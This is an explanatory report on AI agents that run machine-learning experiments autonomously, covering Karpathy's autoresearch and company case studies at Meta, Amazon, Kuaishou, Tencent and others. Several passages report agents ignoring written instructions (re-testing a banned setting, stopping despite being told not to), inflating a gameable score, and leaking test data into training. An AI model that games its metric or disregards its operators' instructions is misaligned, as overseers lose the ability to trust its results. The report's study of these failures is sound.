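# Machine-learning research by groups of AI agents: how common it is, what institutional knowledge it needs, and what that means for the pace of AI progress

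## How an autonomous research loop works

Much of the research behind machine-learning models consists of repeating one short cycle. Someone changes a detail of how a model trains, runs the training, compares the result with the best so far, keeps or discards the change, and decides what to try next. By 2026, AI agents could run this cycle on their own for days. A *research agent* is a language model with tools that designs, runs and interprets experiments without a human request for each one. The cycle it repeats is an *autonomous research loop*.

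The best-known small example of an autonomous research loop is *autoresearch*, released in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla. It runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) and is simple enough to describe in full.

### The loop in Karpathy's autoresearch

The project gives an agent a working program that trains a small language model. It has three main files. `prepare.py`, which stays fixed, downloads the training text, builds the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens, the pieces a model reads) and contains the scoring code. `train.py` holds the model's design, the training procedure and their settings, and the agent may change anything in it. The human edits `program.md`, a page of plain-English instructions to the agent, instead of the code.

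Each run trains for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up, which makes very different changes comparable. A bigger model, for instance, gets through less text in that time, so it has to learn enough from each passage to make up the difference. The drawback, as Karpathy notes, is that results from different kinds of GPU are not comparable.

The score is *validation bits per byte*, which measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on:

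bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens in the text) ÷ (number of bytes in the text)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A score of 1 means the model could compress the unseen text to one bit per byte, compared with eight in plain storage. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens matters because a larger vocabulary makes tokens longer, which alone would change a per-token score.

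The best version of the file so far is the *baseline*, and each new experiment has to beat its score. If a run does, the agent keeps the edited file as the new baseline. If not, the agent restores the old file and tries something else. This rule is greedy, so the agent discards a change that would help only in combination with another.

A language model's *harness* is the software around it, which provides its tools, memory, checks, and rules for starting and stopping. Autoresearch has a minimal harness. Karpathy tells users to open an ordinary coding agent such as Claude or Codex in the project folder, turn off its permission prompts, and direct it to `program.md`. The most important check is the ban on editing `prepare.py`, which contains the scoring code, because an agent that could change that code could improve its score without improving the model.

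### What 700 experiments produced

At five minutes per run, an agent can complete twelve experiments an hour and roughly a hundred in a night. VentureBeat reported that Karpathy's agent ran 126 experiments in one overnight session and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, about 2.8%. The agent discards most of its attempts. A chart in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* shows that it kept 15 of 83 experiments in one session.

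The project became famous for the result of a longer session, in which Karpathy left an agent working for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that these changes, applied together to a larger model, cut training time by 11%. Karpathy's own records show a similar drop. The parent project, his *nanochat* (2025), ranks entries by "time to GPT-2", which is how long a machine with eight high-end GPUs takes to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined measure of 22 tests. In *Leaderboard*, the notes that accompany the ranking, Karpathy records a drop from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (10.9%) on March 9, 2026. He writes that every improvement in the new entry, which has 24 layers, came from autonomous research on a 12-layer model.

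The figure of 700 is higher than the published setup would produce, since twelve runs an hour for 48 hours makes 576. Karpathy credits a private version of autoresearch, which may have used shorter or overlapping runs.

Most of the saved time came from stopping training sooner. The launch command for the new entry differs from the previous one in only one setting, which has the model train on 8.7 tokens of text per parameter instead of 9.5, about 8% less. With the improved recipe, that was still enough to pass the GPT-2 threshold. Karpathy ran it five times, and the average test score was 0.2690 against a threshold of 0.2565, so a lucky run does not explain the record. At the $24 an hour he quotes for such a machine, the saving is about $5 per model. The same percentage saving would be worth a great deal on a frontier model if the changes carried over that far. The experiment shows them carrying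 over from 12 layers to 24.

Some findings do not carry over to full-size models. One of the changes in the 83-experiment session halved the batch, the amount of text that the model processes before each update of its weights, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. A smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes. Yet Karpathy had found a month earlier that his 26-layer model trained better with a batch of about a million tokens. Five-minute runs favour changes that help a small model within that time, so someone has to test those changes again at full size.

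METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classes the nanochat result as anecdotal evidence of how much agents speed up AI research. That seems right, because the result is one success on one code base, with no comparison group.

### What the score can and cannot settle

A keep-or-revert rule depends on the agent telling a real improvement from luck. Karpathy trained the same nanochat model seven times with the same command, and the combined test score ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three runs scored below the GPT-2 threshold, though the average of all seven was above it. Bits per byte is steadier, but it also varies from run to run, and an agent that ignores this will keep some changes that had no effect.

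Newer models sometimes deal with noise in the results without being told to. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar loop and gave its agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and those runs tended to score near the top. In 42 runs, the agents also found that repeating an identical experiment with the same random seed still changes the score slightly, because GPUs do not compute in exactly the same way each time.

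A second difficulty is that the loop scores every change on the same held-out text, so after hundreds of attempts the surviving changes may suit that text in particular. According to VentureBeat, a user raised this in the project's discussion forum within days of the release. The 11% result partly addresses this concern, since the changes behind it also held up on a larger model and on a different set of tests.

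The loop works only on problems with a quick automatic score. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, a podcast interview, Karpathy says that if you cannot evaluate something, you cannot hand it to the loop. Where a score exists, the method can be used well beyond model training. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, applied a variant to Liquid, the company's 20-year-old template software. About 120 experiments made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmark. Willison points out that the effort depended on 974 existing tests, which could catch a change that made the software faster by breaking it.

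The loop also has to keep track of what it has already tried. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and in the basic design the whole history of experiments goes into that window before every new choice. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026) calculates how the amount of reading grows. If each experiment adds s tokens to the history, the model reads about s × n tokens before choosing experiment n, and the total over the session grows with the square of n. In one of the paper's test tasks, each experiment added about 3,000 tokens, mostly code. At that rate the model would read 300,000 tokens before the hundredth experiment and 2.1 million before the seven-hundredth. A loop that runs for weeks therefore has to summarise its history, look things up in it or forget parts of it, and these methods do not work equally well.

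### Many agents at once

Autoresearch uses one agent that follows one path. Karpathy expected that to change quickly. "All LLM frontier labs will do this," he wrote in a post that Kahn quotes. He described a *swarm*, in which many research agents work in parallel on related experiments and share at least some results. They would tune small models together and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones, and people could contribute "on the edges." The goal, in his view, was "to emulate a research community" of PhD students rather than a single student.

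Running the loop in parallel allows more experiments but makes it harder to build on their results. A lone agent starts each experiment from a baseline that includes all its earlier successes. Twenty agents may each improve the same baseline at the same time, and their improvements may not add up. Settings interact, as Karpathy says in the No Priors interview, so after one is tuned the others may need to change too. The agents therefore need a way to merge changes, test the combination and announce a new baseline. They also need a shared record that includes failures, or they will repeat each other's mistakes. An agent that launches sixteen experiments at once gets answers sooner but learns less from each, because it chooses all sixteen before seeing any results.

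Karpathy sketches a solution in which people, along with an agent that reads new papers and code, add ideas to a single queue. Worker agents try ideas from the queue, and whatever works goes into a shared branch of the code. He also imagines volunteers lending their computers. A volunteer might try 10,000 ideas to find a good one, but checking it takes only a few runs. The obstacle is security, because checking means running a stranger's code.

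An early attempt came within days, on the night of March 8, 2026, when 35 agents on Hyperspace AI's network ran 333 experiments and shared their successes. One agent found a better way to set the model's initial weights, which cut its loss by 21%, and within hours 23 others had adopted the idea. VentureBeat's account rests on posts by the company's chief executive. The 21% gain probably reflects a weak starting point, since 126 experiments on Karpathy's well-tuned code gained less than 3%. The agents also "rediscovered" several standard techniques, but language models have read about those techniques in training. The episode does show that a finding can spread through a swarm in hours without a person passing it on.

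### Older methods of automatic search

Automatic search over training settings is older than language models. By 2012 researchers had published random search and several methods that build a statistical model of which *hyperparameters* (settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers) tend to score well and use it to pick the next trial. Neural architecture search applied the same idea to the design of the network. All these methods choose from options that a person defined in advance. Language models remove that limit because they can rewrite the program itself. *The AI Scientist* (2024) described a system that generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. AIDE, from the same period, treats machine-learning engineering as a search through a tree of code versions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves programs by having language models propose changes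 and automatic tests select among them. One result was faster code for GPUs.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented the older methods. He replied that architecture search as it used to exist was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on autoresearch itself. They ran each of nine methods three times, with 24 hours of GPU time per run and a starting score of about 0.991. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, free to edit the code, lowered the score to 0.9770 on average. TPE, a statistical method from 2011 that could adjust only 14 listed settings, reached 0.9768, which is effectively a tie because scores varied by 0.002 to 0.003 between repeats. An agent running on a smaller open model, restricted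 to the same 14 settings, barely improved on the starting score.

These models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have replaced them. The more lasting finding is that showing a mid-sized language model the full list of earlier trials did not visibly help it avoid crashes. The two methods that did this crashed for lack of GPU memory in 48% and 61% of their runs, while random search crashed in 56%. Frontier models that edited the code crashed in only 3% to 5% of runs. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical algorithm tracked the search and passed its running summary to Claude, which chose about 30% of the trials. The algorithm's record-keeping and the language model's general knowledge of training evidently complement each other.

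### Standard infrastructure and institutional knowledge

Two questions about these loops matter for the pace of AI progress. The first is whether research agents are becoming standard infrastructure for teams that build models, as version control and automated testing already are. The second is what such agents would have to learn over months of work to be more useful than a fast beginner.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of the company's own work, describes the present stage as one in which agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. That could be true of a few enthusiasts or of everyone in the building. Four tests separate infrastructure from a popular tool:

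- It is on by default. A new project starts with research agents already at work, and a team that does not want them has to switch them off.
- The team shares it. Most members rely on the same system and the same *experiment record*, the stored history of what agents and people tried, under which conditions, and with what result. Twenty researchers with twenty private agents do not meet this test.
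- It keeps running between projects, and its record carries over to the next one.
- People miss it when it is gone. An outage or a withdrawn licence slows the team's work, and someone can say by how much.

Autoresearch, as published, fails all four tests. One person starts it in the evening and reads the log in the morning, and only the winning changes reach the shared code. The number of users and the amount of AI-written code are relevant to the second test at most. Reports of agents working on production models need the same scrutiny, because a company can get an impressive result from a system it ran only once.

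*Institutional knowledge* is what a team has learned that outlasts any one member or session, including its procedures, past results, known failures and judgement about what to try. Karpathy suggests in the No Priors interview that a research organisation is, in effect, a set of text files that describe the roles and how they fit together. One could then compare versions of such files by how much progress each produces. His `program.md` is deliberately bare, so an agent that starts from it brings only the knowledge from its language model's training.

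Institutional knowledge has two parts, which agents may acquire at very different speeds. One part, *operational knowledge*, is knowing how to get an experiment to run correctly. Karpathy's leaderboard notes contain many examples. He writes that 32 sequences at a time per GPU is ideal, but recommends 16 for a 26-layer model, which would otherwise run out of memory. He also advises against odd numbers of layers because they give the model awkward dimensions. Such lessons are easy to write down, and a failed run usually reveals the mistake.

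*Research judgement* is the ability to tell which questions, ideas and measures are worth pursuing. Agents learn much less about this from a failed run. In an earlier Prime Intellect experiment, agents made about 10,000 runs to reduce the number of training steps that a small model needs. They beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 2%, reaching 2,930. Prime Intellect found them very good at trying many settings and combining known methods.

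The largest gain among nanochat's first five entries came from changing the training data. Karpathy had tried many times to switch to FineWeb, DCLM or Olmo, and every attempt made things worse. Then a contributor with the username ddudek tried ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. The entry built on it cut the time to GPT-2 from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%, more than twice the proportion that the 700 experiments saved a few days later. The public version of autoresearch could not have found this improvement, because its agent may not edit the file that sets the training data. A careless record could also have prevented it. "Changing the dataset does not help" was a fair summary of Karpathy's experience until March 2026, but an agent that followed it would never have tried ClimbMix. A *dead end*, meaning a recorded approach that failed and that nobody should repeat under the same conditions, is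 safe to rely on only if the record names those conditions, which here were the three datasets Karpathy had tried.

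## What companies report from running agents on production models

Karpathy's agent trained a small model for five minutes at a time, and no customer depended on the outcome. Companies have since had research agents work on the models behind their products, mostly models that choose which advertisement, video or book a person sees. A single experiment on such a model can occupy several GPUs for most of a day. The score the agent tries to improve only approximates what the company wants, such as sales or viewing time. The final check is usually an *A/B test*, in which one random group of users gets the new model and another keeps the old one.

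Most published cases involve recommendation or advertising, because clicks and purchases there feed a numerical score that agents can try to raise, and even a small gain is worth a lot of money. None involves training a frontier language model. The cases cannot show how often such projects work, because nearly all the accounts come from the people who built the agents, and a team whose agents achieved nothing has little reason to write it up. They are better evidence of what happens when agents run for weeks, since several authors describe their failures in detail.

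### Experiments that run for days

In March 2026 Meta described its Ranking Engineer Agent, which works on the models that rank advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Training one of these models takes hours or days, much longer than an ordinary session with a coding assistant. The agent therefore launches a job, leaves a background system to wait for it and shuts down. When the job finishes, the agent resumes from its saved state. This lets it work on one project for weeks.

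The agent takes its ideas from a database of past experiments and from a companion agent that studies the current model and recent research. Its plan has three phases: it tests ideas separately and in parallel (validation), combines the promising ones to see whether their gains add up (combination), and spends the rest of the compute budget refining the best candidates (exploitation). Before starting, the agent estimates how much GPU compute the plan will use, and an engineer has to approve the plan. Runs pause or stop when they reach the compute limit. If a job runs out of memory or its training becomes unstable, the agent consults a list of common failures and adjusts the plan without asking anyone.

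Meta writes that on the first six models the agent's work "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches", but does not say how it measured accuracy. A mature ranking model can hardly become twice as accurate, so the claim may mean that the agent's improvements were twice the usual size. The labour figure is easier to interpret, since three engineers prepared improvements for eight models, which would previously have taken two engineers per model, or sixteen in all. The three were early adopters and may have been unusually good with the tool. Their improvements were also still proposals for launch, and some may have failed later tests.

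Meta's agent resembles standard infrastructure more than autoresearch does. It keeps a central record of experiments and draws on the whole history for each new round of ideas. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a system for recommendation models that also keeps its state between sessions and runs many experiments in parallel.

### How a twelve-week campaign goes wrong

The most useful account of failure comes from Amazon. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of the company's book recommendations.

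One system learns an *embedding* for each book, a list of 128 numbers, so that books with the same buyers get similar lists. Each experiment takes 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, and the agents ran more than 60. The other system gives each book a *Semantic ID*, a short sequence of codes that runs from a broad group to a narrow one. Each experiment on this system takes 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU, and the agents ran more than 150. One embedding experiment costs about 760 times as much as one Semantic ID experiment.

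Different teams developed the two systems, but the same four problems appeared in both. A fifth problem, metric fixation, appeared only with Semantic IDs, where there are several competing measures.

| Failure mode | What happens | Embeddings (60+ experiments) | Semantic IDs (150+ experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fragility | Experiments fail for reasons unrelated to the idea | 18% of experiments | 37% in the worst session |
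| Memory decay | Agents repeat what has already failed | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Stagnation | Agents keep making tiny changes in an exhausted direction | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments |
| Cost asymmetry | Agents ignore the cost of an experiment relative to its likely gain | Computing time lost with each crash | 10 experiments |
| Metric fixation | Agents raise the score without asking whether it measures the right thing | Not applicable | None of 15 sessions met all three targets |

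Infrastructure failures could last a long time. In one session, eleven experiments in a row produced nothing because the scoring program could not finish within its ten-minute limit, and the agent kept running experiments until a person stepped in. On the embedding system, a bug put the work of several GPUs onto one, which ran for more than ten hours.

Because of memory decay, agents can repeat failed experiments even when the institutional knowledge is written down. Early experiments with Semantic IDs showed that training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, made the model fit its training examples too closely. The team wrote "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test" in the agent's `program.md`. The agents still tried it at least six times over several sessions, each time reasoning that the context was now different. They were wrong every time, though such reasoning is sometimes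 right, as it was when nanochat changed its dataset. Agents can ignore a written instruction, so to enforce this one, the harness would have to reject the setting before the run starts.

Metric fixation arose from the score for Semantic IDs, *weighted coherence*, which measures how similar the books within a group are:

weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities within groups at the first, second and third levels of the code. The agents found they could easily raise the score by allowing more codes, which made each group smaller and its books more alike. With enough codes, the deepest groups held single books, which made the hierarchy unusable. The team limited the number of levels and added targets for group size and for how well each group kept to one genre.

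No session met all three targets at once. Chandran and colleagues attribute this to a real conflict between the targets, so the result is weak evidence that the agents fixated on the metric. The fact that the agents never questioned the score is stronger evidence. A person drew the conclusion from the agents' 150 experiments and designed a separate processing step outside the model.

The team's remedies are "prevent, persist, redirect". *Prevent* means catching faults before an expensive run. On the embedding system, an agent called the Code Fixer rewrites every training script before the script runs. In its first use it corrected 14 bugs, one of which would have left an eight-GPU job running on a single GPU for over ten hours. The Semantic ID system has no Code Fixer because its experiments are cheap enough that it can undo a change that fails. *Persist* means storing findings where every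 later session can read them. This made repeated mistakes rarer but did not end them, as the 100-epoch case shows.

*Redirect* means changing the direction of the search when progress stalls. For Semantic IDs, a person did this between sessions. For embeddings, another agent, the Criticizer, writes a few sentences suggesting a different approach when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. Its best advice was that the weakness lay in the input data, not the model. The main agent then described each book by the books that people bought with it and by those books' neighbours. Over the next three experiments, the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98%.

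Each remedy coincided with a higher score. The score was 4.17% with a single agent editing code, 5.48% after Amazon added the Code Fixer, and 6.90% after it added the Criticizer. But each stage started from the discoveries of the previous one, so some of the rise would probably have happened without the remedies. Amazon did not run the versions side by side, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the remedies from that of the earlier discoveries.

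### How much the models improved

Those percentages are values of *Recall@6*, which measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books closest to one they have already bought. Engineers had reached a baseline of 3.79% by hand. The agents reached 6.90%, or 1.82 times the baseline, on the best of eleven test dates, and averaged 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline, over all eleven.

The comparison is also uneven because the hand-tuned version took four engineer-weeks, while the agents worked over about ten weeks. The result shows that agents could greatly improve the hand-tuned version, but not that people with the same time and computing power would have done worse. The Semantic ID baseline took even less work, two or three days. The agents raised its weighted coherence from 0.348 to 0.691 in their first phase, and it reached its final 0.735 after a person changed the kind of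 data that went into the model.

The best example of research judgement in the Amazon study is an improvement unrelated to the score. The hand-tuned embeddings covered only the roughly 17% of books that customers had bought together with another book. While running an experiment on something else, an agent noticed the gap and added a fallback that computes an embedding from a book's text. Coverage rose 5.8-fold, to nearly the whole catalogue. Nobody had asked for this, but the agent could see the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data.

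The largest campaign was at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentX-Model, a system that completed 636 experiments in about 25 days. A Research Agent reads papers and earlier results and writes a proposal, which a separate reviewing agent must approve. A Model Agent then carries it out in several rounds of coding and training. Some experiments reproduce a published method on the production model, some follow up an earlier result, and some combine changes from different experiments. People set the goals and decide what goes live.

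The agents' score is *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example, such as a video someone watched, above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Of the 636 experiments, 560 (88%) scored above the production baseline. Yang and colleagues warn that this is not a success rate, because many follow-ups and combinations start from a model that already beats the baseline. An experiment can make such a model worse and still count among the 560. Reproductions start from the baseline, and 71 of 102 (70%) beat it.

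Even that lower figure is flattering, because an experiment's result is the best of its rounds:

b = max(AUC₁, AUC₂, …, AUCₖ)

When the team trained identical code repeatedly, AUC varied with a standard deviation of 0.0010 to 0.0022, depending on the setting. An experiment counts as above the baseline if it leads by more than 0.000001. Suppose that a change has no effect and that the baseline's recorded score is typical of its runs. Each round then has about an even chance of landing above the baseline, and the chance that at least one of k rounds does is 1 − (½)ᵏ, which is 75% for two rounds and 87.5% for three. A long series of useless changes, with three rounds each, would therefore produce almost the same share as the 560 out of 636 (88%).

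The largest gains are much too big to be luck. In the business setting that accounted for most of the experiments (527), the best AUC rose from 0.7737 to 0.7974, about eleven times the standard deviation. But luck could explain the gain in the setting where engineers had already optimised the model most heavily. The best of 47 experiments there led by 0.0018, or 1.6 standard deviations, and the best of 47 repeat runs of one unchanged model would typically lead by more than that.

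A stricter test is whether an experiment beats every comparable experiment it descends from. In the busiest setting, only 7 of 77 follow-ups (9%) and 5 of 120 combinations (4%) did. Compared with their immediate parents alone, 46 of 91 follow-ups scored higher, about what chance would give, but only 6 of 139 combinations beat the stronger of the models they drew on. The best ancestor probably owes its score partly to a lucky run, so an equally good descendant will usually score lower. The stricter test therefore understates how often the agents made progress, while the 88% figure overstates it.

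Progress also slowed quickly. Over the last 16 days in the busiest setting, the agents delivered 453 proposals, all compared with one fixed baseline. The best score reached 0.797167 after six days and rose by only 0.000185 after that, far less than the noise. Meanwhile, the agents moved on to other questions, such as how to simplify the model.

Smaller cases also suggest that the gain from using agents depends on how much work people have already done. PathAI's *Autonomous Agents for ML Research Acceleration* describes an internal hackathon at the company, which analyses tissue samples. One task, recognising which stain a laboratory had used on a slide, had never been a priority. In 17 experiments over 8.5 hours, an agent raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.57 to 0.65. Another task was to improve a model already in production that detects flaws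 in slide images. An agent ran 36 experiments over 60 hours, and none clearly beat the baseline, although one version matched its performance in about 15,000 training steps instead of 25,000.

Instacart, the grocery delivery company, did better with a model that engineers had worked on for years, which predicts delivery times. *What is Agentic Machine Learning?* (Kane, 2026) summarises the company's account. A search of 30 trials cut the model's error by 3.6% compared with the version in production. In a separate task, extracting product details for the catalogue, 25 rounds raised recall (the share of correct details found) by 8.1 percentage points. Kane works for Chalk, which sells data software for such loops, and so has an interest in their success.

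### Tests on real users

Better scores on stored data do not guarantee a better product, and Amazon's results still await that check. Chandran and colleagues had begun live trials of both systems but had no results when they wrote. Kuaishou has gone further. Yang and colleagues report the five latest A/B tests of models from their agents, each in a different part of the business:

- a change to how the model spreads its attention improved "acquisition efficiency" by 10–15%
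- two other changes raised advertising spending in the groups they targeted, one by 15–20% and the other by 5–10%
- removing unneeded training objectives raised watch time by 0.3–0.8%, with a model about 10% smaller
- a change that also corrected the model's predictions raised daily active users by 0.5–1%

These are the strongest results in any of the company accounts, because randomly assigning users can separate a model's effect from other influences. But the ranges are coarse and have no margins of error, and each test uses its own measure. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many models failed such a test.

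An A/B test also doesn't measure what engineers would have built in the same time, since it only compares the new model with the old one. The team behind the original system tried to estimate this in *AgentX* (2026), which reports that three agent workers turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch within three weeks, and delivered 3.7 times the business value of an engineer working by hand. The changes increased time spent in the app by 0.561%. About one idea in 37 was fit for launch, similar to the ratio in Karpathy's 700 experiments.

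Live use can also reveal a fault that the agents' score cannot detect. One of Kuaishou's new models raised AUC from 0.7737 to 0.7789, and reviewers then found that its predictions were too high in live use. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can double every one of them and keep the same AUC. The team checks for this with a ratio:

PCOC = sum of predicted values ÷ sum of observed values

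A value of 1 means the predictions are right on average. The Research Agent first suspected that the training penalty for this error was too weak, but making it ten times as strong in a diagnostic experiment barely changed the correction the model learned. The agents then calculated a correction directly from the training data. This correction cut the error on test data by about 23% in two healthy runs. However, the repaired model's AUC was only 0.7756 in one run and 0.7753 in the other, so about two-thirds of the original ranking gain was lost, and the rest was smaller than the noise.

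At Instacart, the agents' score sometimes rose because of mistakes. According to Kane's summary, one agent joined its data tables wrongly and let information from the future into the training examples. Another looked at the held-out test data while choosing its settings, and several produced features that indirectly revealed the answer. Each mistake makes a model look better, so a keep-or-revert rule keeps it and later experiments build on it. Kane points out that an engineer who sees four experiments a week may notice a suspiciously good feature, but nobody reads them when there are four an hour. Making the scoring code read-only, as Karpathy and Amazon did, does not prevent these errors, because they enter through the data.

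Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has had mixed live results. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that ran for 78 days in three of the company's businesses. The system follows a fixed sequence of steps and lets a language model make decisions only at certain points, so it is less autonomous than the systems at Meta and Kuaishou. In a payment app, a new recommendation model raised revenue per thousand views by 10–31% in four of seven regional groups and made no difference in the other three. Among customers of a different phone carrier, the system identified nine groups in which the new model would lose money, and the operators switched those groups back to the old rules. The paper gives no margins of error for individual groups.

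The system at Tencent was perhaps most useful for finding broken data. It traced an unnoticed fault that had duplicated training examples two or three times over in an earlier round of modelling. In another business, it found three problems with the source tables before training began, any of which could have ruined the model without causing an error message.

### Choosing what to try

Agents have had more trouble with problems that reward a new approach. Nokia Bell Labs gave them the problem of finding the stored document that resolves each new fault report from a telephone network. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) compares eight campaigns that used various language models and either one agent or several. The best model the agents built ranked a correct document first for 34.3% of the reports, compared with 20.0% for a standard model that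 people had built in the same way and 38.0% for the company's best system. The gap between the agents' model and the company's system was wider when a correct document could be anywhere in the first ten, at 63.0% and 78.3%.

The company's system is ahead because it combines several models, trains on extra generated data and uses another model to re-rank the results. In some of the campaigns, the researchers described these techniques in the agents' instructions, but no agent tried any of them, much as Amazon's agents ignored a written warning. In every campaign, the agents kept adjusting a single model, often in arbitrary steps, such as raising the maximum document length from 256 tokens to 384 without checking how long the documents were. The agents' language models included Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Min and colleagues accept that the stronger models that have since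 appeared may behave differently.

Yang and colleagues tested the choice of experiments more directly, by replaying Kuaishou's own experiment record. Each selection method could pick up to 20 past experiments and was given only the results of those it picked. In the busiest setting, the best AUC found averaged 0.7800 when a language model chose freely and 0.7823 when experiments were picked at random. With only three runs of each, the difference means little. Random picking also had an advantage it would lack in real research, because people and agents had already thought every experiment in the record worth running. Still, the language model could read each candidate's code before choosing, and this did not visibly improve its results. Summaries of earlier experiments did not consistently help it either.

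Written instructions did help Kuaishou's agents prepare experiments properly. After a person approved the Model Agent's proposed new instructions for drafting implementation plans, the share of first drafts that contained all the required parts rose from 37.5% to 95%. That probably overstates the benefit, since the test used the same 40 cases whose failures had led to the new instructions. Still, the result fits the difference between the two kinds of institutional knowledge, since these agents could use operational knowledge once someone had written it down, but written experience did little for their research judgement.

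PathAI's engineers narrowed that gap by writing down how to read the training logs, for example how to tell an unstable model from one that needs more training. Their agent did not always work out from the logs what had gone wrong, but it reasoned better with this guidance. When the agent got stuck, a short hint worked better than a restart.

An agent can also find improvements by combining changes that failed earlier. *What 200+ autonomous machine learning experiments taught us* (Mahmud, 2026) describes an agent at Rocket, an American lender, that ran more than 220 experiments on a business classification model in one night. About 14% succeeded, and the main measure improved by roughly 3%, even though the model had already been tuned automatically. After more than a hundred experiments, the agent went back to several failed changes and tried them together. The best version needed seven changes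 at once, most of which had seemed harmful on their own.

Mahmud writes that no smaller combination of the seven did as well. Testing all 126 smaller combinations would have taken more than half the night's experiments, so the agent probably checked only some. An agent that discarded every failed change would have missed the best model.

### Time saved, and for whom

Most of the companies say that agents save time, but few measured it. Chandran and colleagues estimate that Amazon saved about eight engineer-weeks. Their estimate includes the work of running the same 220 experiments by hand, even those that crashed or were repeats. A person probably wouldn't have tested 100 epochs six times, as the agents did. Ao and colleagues say that setting up a new business at Tencent now takes about three days. They recall that it used to take about 14, but acknowledge that nobody recorded the earlier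 figure.

The Nokia project took 10 weeks, compared with 10 months for the company's best system, and the best single campaign cost $150 to $200 in language-model charges. However, the agents started with the data, code and scoring from the human project. They also needed what Min and colleagues call "babysitting", because they repeated experiments, left GPU memory unused and stopped early despite instructions never to stop. The researchers eventually wrote a short script that restarted the agent every time it quit.

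Success rates are also hard to compare. *Test Every Idea, Together* (Sastry, 2026), a proposal for a conference talk, reports that agents at the data-storage company NetApp succeeded with 20 of 27 ideas (74%), compared with 14% at Rocket and about 3% in Karpathy's two-day session. But NetApp's researchers supply the ideas, and a success there can be a new capability as well as a better score. Karpathy's agent had to think of its own changes and beat a baseline that rose with every success.

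The NetApp system, Project Nexus, is nevertheless a good example of what shared infrastructure could look like. It runs around the clock, and anyone on the team can add ideas to a single queue in ordinary language and see what others have tried. An experiment costs $7 to $22 in computing, and the time from idea to result fell from about two weeks to hours. Three of the results improved models in production.

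A system can serve several businesses within a company even if few people rely on it. Tencent's system covered three businesses and drew on a list of 400 known pitfalls, which a script had compiled from human-written documentation. But all 1,624 recorded commands came from two developers' accounts, 88% of them from one account. More than half of the commands only read from a database. Only 76 started a training job on GPUs, and 59% of those succeeded. Eight engineers used Nexus, but Sastry's figures cover only its first two weeks in production, too short a time to tell whether the engineers rely on it.

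## How widely research agents are used

Most companies that have described their research agents relied on a few people to run them, such as three engineers at Meta and two developers at Tencent. *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), a report on how the company uses AI agents to develop its own models, gives figures for OpenAI's entire research organisation. Use there is heavy and growing fast, but the figures cover coding agents of every kind and don't separate those that fix a bug on request from those that run experiments all night. Most surveys of other organisations have the same limitation.

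### OpenAI's "research intern"

*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in October 2025 that AI would work at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and that a stronger AI researcher would follow by March 2028. The main announcement in OpenAI's September report was that it had met the first deadline. By OpenAI's definition, a research intern "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person days.

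The definition sets no minimum success rate and lets people step in, so a system could qualify even if it needed help with most tasks of that length. OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writes that the company met the goal "according to its own metrics".

The 2028 system is supposed to advance deep learning and AI safety under human supervision. Kahn explains that it would set its own research questions, which today's agents at OpenAI rarely do. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, may have softened this goal. Tokenfeed's *OpenAI discovers humans are in fact worth keeping around*, which is satirical but apparently factual, quotes a blog post in which they describe a "tandem" of people and machines instead of full automation.

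### What an agent-workday measures

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculates these figures at the prices an outside customer would pay, so they measure how much work the agents process, not what they cost the company. The median member would use about $150,000 worth of tokens in a year of 250 working days. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

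The best-known figure in the report is that the organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Jungco explains that the total includes agents running in parallel and the subagents that other agents launch:

agent-workdays per human workday = (total agent hours ÷ 8) ÷ total human workdays

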